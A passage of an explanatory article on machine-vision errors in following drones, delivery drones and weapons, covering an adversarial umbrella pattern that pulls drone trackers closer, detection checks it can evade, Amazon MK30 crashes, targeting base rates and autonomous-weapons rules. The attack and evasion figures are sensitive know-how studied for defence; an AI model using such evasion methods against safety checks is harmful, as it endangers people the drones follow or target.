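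Xie and colleagues suspect that the two smaller drones lack a check on the tracker's state that the Mini 4 Pro has. Their shorter starting distance is probably also part of the reason. A drone that follows at 2 metres comes within half a metre if the box falls to a quarter of its true height. The Mini 4 Pro, starting from 12 metres, would need a much larger error to come that close.

The test shows that the error occurs in products on sale, but ten flights are too few to show that the HoverAir is more vulnerable than the Neo. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

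Bell writes in *UC Irvine Researchers Expose Critical Security Vulnerability in Autonomous Drones* that the team reported the problem to DJI and HoverAir. Bell adds that criminals could use such an umbrella to evade a police drone, and that someone being stalked with a drone could use it to bring the drone down.

### When an ordinary umbrella raises the alarm

A drone could check the tracker's box against other evidence. VOGUES, an existing defence, compares the box with the output of a separate object detector and raises an alarm if the two overlap by less than half. It also estimates the person's pose and checks whether the body moves as a human body normally does.

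The FlyTrap study tested this check with and without umbrellas. The table gives the average alarm rate for the four trackers.

| What the camera filmed | Alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Person without an umbrella | 3.7% |
| Person with an ordinary umbrella | 66.3% |
| FlyTrap umbrella | 88.8% |
| FlyTrap umbrella designed to avoid the check | 52.4% |

The check meant to catch attackers raised more alarms for an ordinary umbrella than for the pattern designed to evade it, although the trackers mostly kept working normally. An umbrella hides the head and shoulders, which probably leaves the detector and the pose estimate with too little information.

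Most such alarms would be false even if the check never missed an attack. If one umbrella in a thousand had a hostile pattern and the other 999 triggered alarms at the measured rate, there would be about 660 alarms, and only one would be genuine.

Xie's team had to rebuild one part of VOGUES and adapt it from many targets to one, so the original might perform differently. The team also tested PercepGuard, which checks whether the shape and movement of the bounding box over ten frames fit a pedestrian. It rarely raised false alarms and caught 60.7% of the basic attacks, but only 2.8% of those designed to evade it.

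### The camera that followed a bald head

On 24 October 2020, the Scottish football club Inverness Caledonian Thistle played Ayr United in a match that supporters could watch only online. Digital Trends' *A.I. fail as robot TV camera follows bald head instead of soccer ball* explains that the club used an automatic camera made by Pixellot instead of a camera operator. The camera repeatedly lost the ball and followed a linesman's bald head.

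The camera "intermittently" followed the linesman's bald head instead of the ball, according to STV News' *Camera confuses linesman’s bald head for ball during match*, and viewers missed some of the action. Pixellot acknowledged the problem and said it was working on an improvement. Inverness Courier's *Inverness Caley Thistle fans puzzled after unmanned camera followed linesman's head* adds that the ball was light-coloured and sunlight was reflecting off the head.

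Size may have contributed to the confusion. A football is about 22 centimetres across and a head about 18, but a head 30 metres from the camera would look about 1.6 times as wide as a ball 60 metres away. A linesman also runs up and down the pitch with play, so the software could not always have ruled out the head by its movement. Pixellot has not published the scores its software gave the two objects, so the exact cause remains uncertain.

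The camera stayed in place, and viewers missed only part of a match. The same mistake in a following drone would change where the drone flies. A police drone that made it could send officers to the wrong person, and an armed drone could kill someone.

### Delivery drones that hit things

A delivery drone follows a planned route instead of a person, but it also has to judge distances. Amazon's MK30, which weighs about 36 kilograms, has had several accidents that look like failures of perception. The evidence for that explanation is much stronger for some accidents than for others.

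In the clearest case, an MK30 cut power to its propellers 66 metres above the ground during test flights in Pendleton, Oregon, in December 2024, and a second did the same at 56 metres four minutes later. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), citing accident documents, reports that false readings from the lidar distance sensors indicated that the drones had landed. The NTSB attributed the crashes to an incorrect altitude indication after a recent software update, in a finding reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*.

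Accounts differ on whether rain contributed. Claims Journal reports that the update made the sensors more prone to errors in rain, but according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. Amazon later paused deliveries from January to April 2025 because dust could also disturb the altitude sensors.

Amazon's earlier drone model had metal switches that physically confirmed a landing, and the company left them out of the MK30. Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* reports Amazon's reply that it would be irresponsible to assume the old system would have prevented the crashes. Amazon said it had added "multiple sensor inputs" to guard against false readings.

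In another Pendleton test, in February 2025, engineers placed a cart in the delivery area and flew a second drone above the MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended to avoid it and hit the cart. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) gives the cause as a failure to stay clear of an obstacle. It doesn't establish whether the software missed the cart, misjudged its distance or gave too much weight to the drone overhead.

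On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other. Amazon's ground crew had checked the area for obstacles at about 6:58 a.m., and workers raised the crane between 7:30 and 8:00. The first drone struck it at 9:49, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that reproduces the agency's records. The next check was due around midday, so an obstacle raised just after the morning check could go unnoticed for about five hours.

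AVBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane* reports that Amazon said neither the drones nor their supporting technology had been at fault. That is correct if the design relied only on people to find tall obstacles along the route. But a crane more than 60 metres long is easy to see at close range in clear daylight, and a drone that could detect and avoid it would not have depended on the morning check. The NTSB's factual account does not mention whether either drone's sensors detected the crane.

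Cables are much harder to detect. In November 2025, an MK30 clipped an internet cable while climbing away from a delivery in Waco, Texas, and landed safely. On 20 November 2026, another hit a fibre-optic cable near Detroit just after a delivery and came down on a garage. Javed and Schwartz (2026) report the damage in *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*, and The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable* adds that the drone lost a propeller. The US aviation regulator is investigating.

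A cable one centimetre thick is only one pixel wide at 10 metres with the 1,000-pixel focal length used above. Neither accident has a published cause, but an image like that gives a detector very little information. The drone was also climbing in both cases, so the cable may have been above it, out of view of a downward-facing camera checking for a clear landing place.

### Minimum distances and a second measurement

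The simplest safeguard for a following drone is a minimum distance, but it fails if the drone uses the same box to calculate its distance from a person. Suppose the limit is 5 metres and the drone is 3 metres away. If the tracker reports a quarter of the person's true height, the drone calculates a distance of 12 metres and the limit does not take effect.

The limit therefore needs a separate measurement. Two cameras side by side can provide one, because a nearby object shifts more between their images than a distant one:

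shift in pixels = *f* × distance between the cameras / distance to the object

With the same focal length and cameras 10 centimetres apart, the shift is 8 pixels at 12 metres and 17 pixels at 6 metres. An error of one pixel changes the estimate at 12 metres by less than 2 metres, so the drone could easily detect that it was at half the intended distance. Lidar, radar or ultrasound could provide the same check.

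These sensors have weaknesses too. The projected-light attack behind FlyTrap's 6-metre limit targets stereo cameras, and in Pendleton the distance sensor gave the false reading. A drone is safer if it stops approaching when either measurement indicates danger and moves closer only when the two agree.

The drone also needs room to stop. At 5.6 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, it travels 4.2 metres before it stops. To keep 3 metres from a person, it would have to start braking more than 7 metres away. A drone that normally follows at 2 metres is already too close for that, so a speed limit would protect people better. At 1 metre per second, it would stop in 30 centimetres.

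### Confirming the target

A range sensor keeps the drone at a safe distance from whatever it is following, even if that is the wrong person. To detect when the tracker has switched people, the software can compare the person in the tracking box with stored images of the original target, a step called re-identification. It should do this before updating the template, because a later comparison might use images of the stranger.

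Crowds make this difficult. If the comparison wrongly accepts one stranger in a hundred, and the drone checks 20 strangers after losing its target, it has an 18% chance of accepting at least one of them. A stricter comparison would reject the real target more often, for example after the target puts on a coat. A vision-language model could compare more details, but printed words might mislead it, as they did in the police-car tests.

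Engineers could also make the tracker itself harder to mislead. Xie and colleagues report that most existing defences protect networks that classify images and don't transfer easily to trackers. One defence made for trackers cleans each image in repeated steps, which takes too long for a drone that has to keep up with a moving person.

When the target remains uncertain, the drone can hover and request confirmation from its operator. Hovering is much safer for a camera drone than stopping is for a car on a motorway. The main difficulty is that the operator could get too many requests. If VOGUES ran ten times a second, its 3.7% alarm rate for a person without an umbrella would produce 22 alarms a minute, so the software would have to combine many alarms into one request.

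Operators may also overlook what prompted the question. When the researchers showed 200 people a video of a crowd in which one person held an umbrella on a dry day, 116 did not notice the umbrella. These viewers were not trained operators and had no warning of an attack, so a drone operator might do better, especially if the screen showed the current box next to the original picture of the target.

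Distance makes it harder for police to confirm that a drone is following the right car. Xie and colleagues cite a Skydio police drone that can track a vehicle from 4.8 kilometres away but can read a licence plate only within about 250 metres. Beyond that range, an operator choosing between two similar cars may have no better evidence than the tracker has.

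## Weapons that select the wrong target

An armed drone can make the same visual errors as a camera drone, but its operator may have no chance to correct them before it strikes. The risk depends largely on whether a person or the software chooses the target.

### Who chooses the target

Some weapons hold a target that a person has already chosen. In *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, a talk on military AI, Scharre (2024) describes a demonstration of one in Ukraine. The pilot locked on to a target and let go of the controls, and the drone flew into the target by itself. The software locked on to some pixels and kept the drone centred on them during the approach, without using sophisticated machine learning.

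Visual errors can occur in this kind of attack in three ways. The person may misread the video and choose the wrong object, the lock may settle on something beside the intended object, or the tracker may drift to a look-alike on the way. Each error concerns one object and its immediate surroundings, but software this simple cannot identify what the pixels show, so the drone keeps going even if the target turns out to be an ambulance or a child walks up to it.

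Other weapons search for targets themselves. The operator might set an area, a period and a type of target, and the software compares everything it detects with that description. A labeling error that might make a car brake needlessly can make one of these weapons target a bus. The software also examines far more objects, which creates more chances for a false alarm.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of them, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A weapon sent to hit three tanks that the operator has seen at a crossroads is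 therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent to hit any tank of a given model in the valley is autonomous.

The distinction is less clear for "fire and forget" missiles that find their target after launch. The directive classes them as semi-autonomous if the users' procedures make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in view when the missile's sensor switches on. If a bus drives into view, the missile has to tell it from the target, just as an autonomous weapon would. Just Security, a law and policy site, says that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". A change of orders could allow such a weapon to be used autonomously, without new testing of its vision software unless the rules required it.

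### What counts as an unintended engagement

Directive 3000.09 defines an unintended engagement as "the use of force against persons or objects" that those commanding or operating the weapon "did not intend to be the targets" of US operations. The term also covers "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", meaning more incidental harm than the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

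The directive aims to reduce these engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The requirement to meet mission objectives rules out the safest policy, never firing. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, and has the department's research chief oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

Some errors are hard to classify because the definition depends on intent. Suppose software labels a fuel lorry as a missile launcher and an officer approves the strike. The weapon hits the object the officer approved, but the officer meant to hit a launcher. One investigator might record this as an unintended engagement and another as a correct strike based on bad intelligence, so two armies with the same error rate could publish different counts.

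### Why rare targets produce mostly false alarms

Suppose targeting software examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 10 are lawful targets. It detects 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of the other vehicles.

correct selections = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

wrong selections = 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9

On average, the software makes about 9 correct selections and 100 wrong ones. It classifies 99% of all vehicles correctly, but only 9% of its selections are lawful targets. Better detection would hardly help, because the software would still make 100 wrong selections even if it found all ten targets.

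The share of correct selections depends heavily on how common lawful targets are among the vehicles examined (the base rate). The software is the same throughout the table.

| Lawful targets among 10,000 vehicles | Correct selections | Wrong selections | Share of selections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 90 | 91% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 50 | 99% |

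This software would therefore look excellent in a trial where half the vehicles are targets, although nine in ten of its selections would be wrong in city traffic. For 95% of its selections to be correct when only 10 of the 10,000 vehicles are targets, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 1 in 20,000. By the rule used earlier for clean test records, demonstrating that rate would require testing the software on about 60,000 civilian vehicles without a false alarm, in conditions like those of actual use.

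The calculation also treats all civilian vehicles alike, but a lorry carrying long pipes probably looks more like a missile launcher than a family car does. Wrong selections would then fall mostly on people whose vehicles, loads or clothing are rare in the training data, and a test without such vehicles would underestimate the error rate.

### What a human check adds

Suppose a person reviews every selection in the first row of the table, approving 95% of the correct ones and rejecting 90% of the wrong ones. About 9 correct and 10 wrong selections remain. The review prevents 90 wrong attacks, but more than half of the approved attacks are wrong. A reviewer who rejects 99% of the wrong selections leaves one, while a hurried reviewer who trusts the software and rejects half leaves 50.

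Air & Space Forces Magazine reports a test in which algorithms narrowed down the data and human analysts checked the results. The algorithms alone reached a precision of 44%, people alone about 85%, and the two together more than 95%. The work took about 60 minutes instead of more than 320. An official gave these figures in conversation without saying how many images there were or what share contained targets, so they are not a basis for predicting precision on another battlefield. But they support the claim that people and software together can outperform either alone.

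The time saved can undo part of this benefit if analysts use it to select more targets. If analysts alone make 100 selections at 85% precision, 15 are wrong. If the faster process leads them to make 500 selections at 95% precision, 25 are wrong, even though the error rate has fallen by two-thirds.

Confirmation is also weaker when the reviewer sees only the image that misled the software, like a remote worker advising a robotaxi. A blurred lorry may look like a launcher to both, especially with the word "launcher" already beside it. Earlier footage, another type of sensor or a report from someone nearby would help more, but these take time, and a reviewer who had one hour to check the 109 selections would have 33 seconds for each.

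On 23 March 2003, a US Patriot air-defence battery, which tracks targets by radar rather than cameras, shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, and its operators approved the shot. A UK Ministry of Defence inquiry found that the operators had about one minute to decide, and that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and trust the system. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed too, which left the operators without their main independent check.

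### The missile model that was confidently wrong

Major General Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force intelligence official, described one failure of an experimental target-recognition program. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor viewing a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor viewing several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was confident that it was right 90% of the time.

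This is an extreme case of the gap between confidence scores and real probabilities described at the start. A rule letting a weapon attack only above 80% confidence would have offered no protection, because the scores stayed high while accuracy collapsed.

Simpson attributed the errors to unsuitable training data. That is plausible, but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is unclear from the account which mattered most, or whether the errors were misses, false alarms or wrong labels. The figures show how a narrow test can hide a serious weakness, particularly for targets such as foreign missiles, of which the military has few pictures. However, Simpson gave them from memory in 2021, and they are not evidence of how current models perform.

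### The Marines who somersaulted

A second American account concerns a system that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed to detect people approaching a squad. A group of Marines walked around in front of it for six days to provide training data, and on the seventh day they tried to reach the sensor undetected. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* reports that all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

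The system had been trained mostly on people walking, and the somersaults and the box changed how the Marines moved and looked. Eight misses in eight attempts would suggest a detection rate below about 31% if the attempts were independent, but two pairs of Marines moved together and all the Marines were trying to exploit the same weakness.

The evidence is an anecdote that Phil Root, a DARPA official, told Scharre. Scharre published it in a 2023 book and said that the result did not reflect that year's technology. The detection threshold and false-alarm rate are not public. The system missed people rather than selecting a wrong target, and such misses are dangerous for a squad that relies on the sensor for protection.

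The same kind of miss could harm civilians if a weapon uses a detector to check for people near its target. Software that mainly recognises people who are standing or walking may overlook a wounded person crawling away and treat the area as empty.

### Ukraine and Libya

Pilots controlled most drones in Ukraine remotely when Scharre visited in 2024. Both sides jammed the radio links, which made drones useless before they reached their targets. One response was software that takes over for the last part of the flight. The demonstration Scharre watched is good evidence that this software existed and could hit a chosen target. It doesn't provide an error rate, and a test range has fewer objects that resemble the target than a village does.

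The evidence for weapons in Ukraine that search for their own targets is weaker. Scharre mentions that a Ukrainian company claimed to have used a fully autonomous weapon in combat, but nobody had independently verified this. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service said that Russia's V2U attack drone could find and select targets by itself. The service based this on the drone's components and software, but it belongs to one side in the war, and finding a capability in a drone does not prove how Russian forces used the drone in a particular attack.

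The evidence does not establish that the Kargu-2, a small armed drone made by the Turkish company STM, was the first autonomous weapon to kill people, though it is often described that way. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that drones and autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating forces in 2020. The panel wrote that the weapons' programming let them attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that a Kargu-2 had operated in that mode in any specific attack, or that one had killed anybody. STM's chief executive has said that the drone cannot attack unless an operator presses a button.

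None of these accounts documents a machine-vision system choosing the wrong target in combat. The Patriot case is a confirmed selection error, but the system used radar and had human approval. Simpson's case is a recognition failure in a test. The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that such errors are rare, because an attack drone usually destroys itself, wreckage may not reveal whether the pilot or the software chose the target, and armed forces have reasons to keep the recordings secret.

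### Distinction and precaution

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones. This rule, called distinction, requires more than recognising types of object. A detector could label every lorry and soldier correctly and still select unlawful targets. An ordinary lorry may be a lawful target while it carries ammunition and a civilian object the next day, with no visible change. A soldier who is surrendering, or too badly wounded to fight, is no longer a lawful target, despite wearing the same uniform.

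People who are surrendering or injured also produce some of the unusual visual cues that detectors handle badly. They may crawl, lie still, wave a cloth or walk with their arms raised. These behaviors are rare in ordinary footage, but they are among the most important for a weapon to classify correctly.

The rule of precaution governs what people do before and during an attack. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. When in doubt, they must presume that a person is a civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts that it is bound to distinguish civilians from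 military targets and to take feasible precautions.

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. A crew with seconds to stop an incoming missile can verify less than a planner with an hour. If a person could have checked the target selection in that hour, skipping the check to save time is much harder to justify.

If jamming cuts a drone's link during the last part of its flight, the operator can no longer cancel the attack when a civilian car pulls up. The precautions then have to come earlier, for example by using the weapon only where civilians are unlikely to arrive in the time left, or by programming it to abort or self-destruct under certain conditions. Such programming helps only if the software can recognise those conditions.

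The treaty sets no maximum error rate, but it requires commanders to judge an attack on the information reasonably available to them, including test results. A commander who knows that 91% of a weapon's selections in city traffic would be wrong could hardly defend releasing it there. The conditions of a test matter legally as well as technically, because a commander who knows only that the weapon scored 99% in a desert trial may not recognise the danger.

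### Would software make fewer mistakes than people?

Military supporters of autonomy argue that software doesn't get tired, frightened or angry, and that a machine can hold its fire longer because it has no life to protect. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on these weapons, the United States argued that autonomy could reduce civilian casualties by making attacks more precise. People also select wrong targets. The analysts in the test above had 85% precision, and the base-rate calculation applies to them too.

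Software can also help without choosing targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes how lists of protected sites go out of date, while phone locations, recent photographs and reports from aid workers could show that civilians have moved in. People can't read all of this in time, but software could point them to the relevant parts. The case for this use is stronger than the case for automatic target selection because the software adds evidence that is independent of the camera image. That evidence still has gaps, since a building full of people without phones could look empty.

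The main difficulty in comparing people with software is that a thousand drones running the same software may all make the same mistake, as Waymo's cars did with the towed pickup. An average error rate on ordinary scenes is a poor measure of that risk. A convincing comparison would test people and software on the same scenes, with realistic numbers of civilians and many unusual cases.

Arthur Holland Michel of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, argues in *Known Unknowns* (2021) that users can foresee in general that a system will meet data it can't handle, but often not when this will happen or what the system will do. More testing reduces the problem but can't remove it, because conflict zones change and opponents try to create unfamiliar conditions.

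The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has called since 2021 for new binding rules on autonomous weapons. It wants states to ban those that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes effective human supervision and limits on the types of target, on the area, duration and scale of use, and on use where civilians are present. These limits would also make target selection more reliable. Keeping a weapon away from civilian traffic raises the share of lawful targets among the objects it examines. In the table above, this can increase correct selections from 9% to 91% or more with no change to the software.

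Governments describe the human role differently, and The Cove, an Australian Army site, compares several of their phrases. Forty-two states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and a British policy requires "appropriate human oversight". The US directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". None of these phrases specifies how much time a person must have to look at a selected target, or what the person must see besides the software's label.

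### US testing rules under revision

Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use, but it doesn't require a person to approve every attack. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles.

Several of the testing rules address the kinds of failure above. Tests must be realistic and include opponents who adapt, as the Marines did. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or environment change substantially. Moving Simpson's program from an oblique view to an overhead one might be such a change. After a weapon enters service, the armed forces must watch for changes that require further testing and be able to reprogram the weapon quickly when it behaves in unintended ways.

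The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to limit these waivers and make the reviews transparent. It also pointed out that the directive doesn't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones.

No new version appeared in 2025. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so the definitions and rules given here come from the 2023 text.

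Annual reviews could help the rules keep up with the technology, but a fast rewrite could weaken them. Arizona senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced the role of human judgement. In a passage quoted by DefenseScoop, he also raised the concern that opponents might trigger incidents by manipulating "hastily fielded systems". If an ally's civilians died in such an incident, the United States could lose access to bases in that country.

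The definition of a weapon may change too. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system, which would include software that only recommends targets. This fits the evidence on human checks, because a recommendation that an analyst approves in a few seconds can be as decisive as a selection by the weapon itself.

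Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against it in February and March. The Senate committee's rules would put limits into law so that a president could not revise them by memorandum.

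### The November 2026 review conference

States have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. Before the convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, Travers (2026) explained in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* that it would deliberate on a possible basis for a future agreement. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, counted 98 states in favour of binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

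The convention works by consensus, so a large majority was not enough. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report on the last day. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from both Russia and the United States. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, notes both the growing calls for regulation or a ban and the argument that the United States may have to develop such weapons if its competitors do.

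The conference ended on Saturday 21 November with states deciding to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that they failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding text. Løvold notes that the planned instrument has no clear content or settled legal status, and that states could still delay adopting it as a binding protocol. Meanwhile, the existing law of war applies, and each state sets its own testing standards.

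Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. That would remove the veto, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties.
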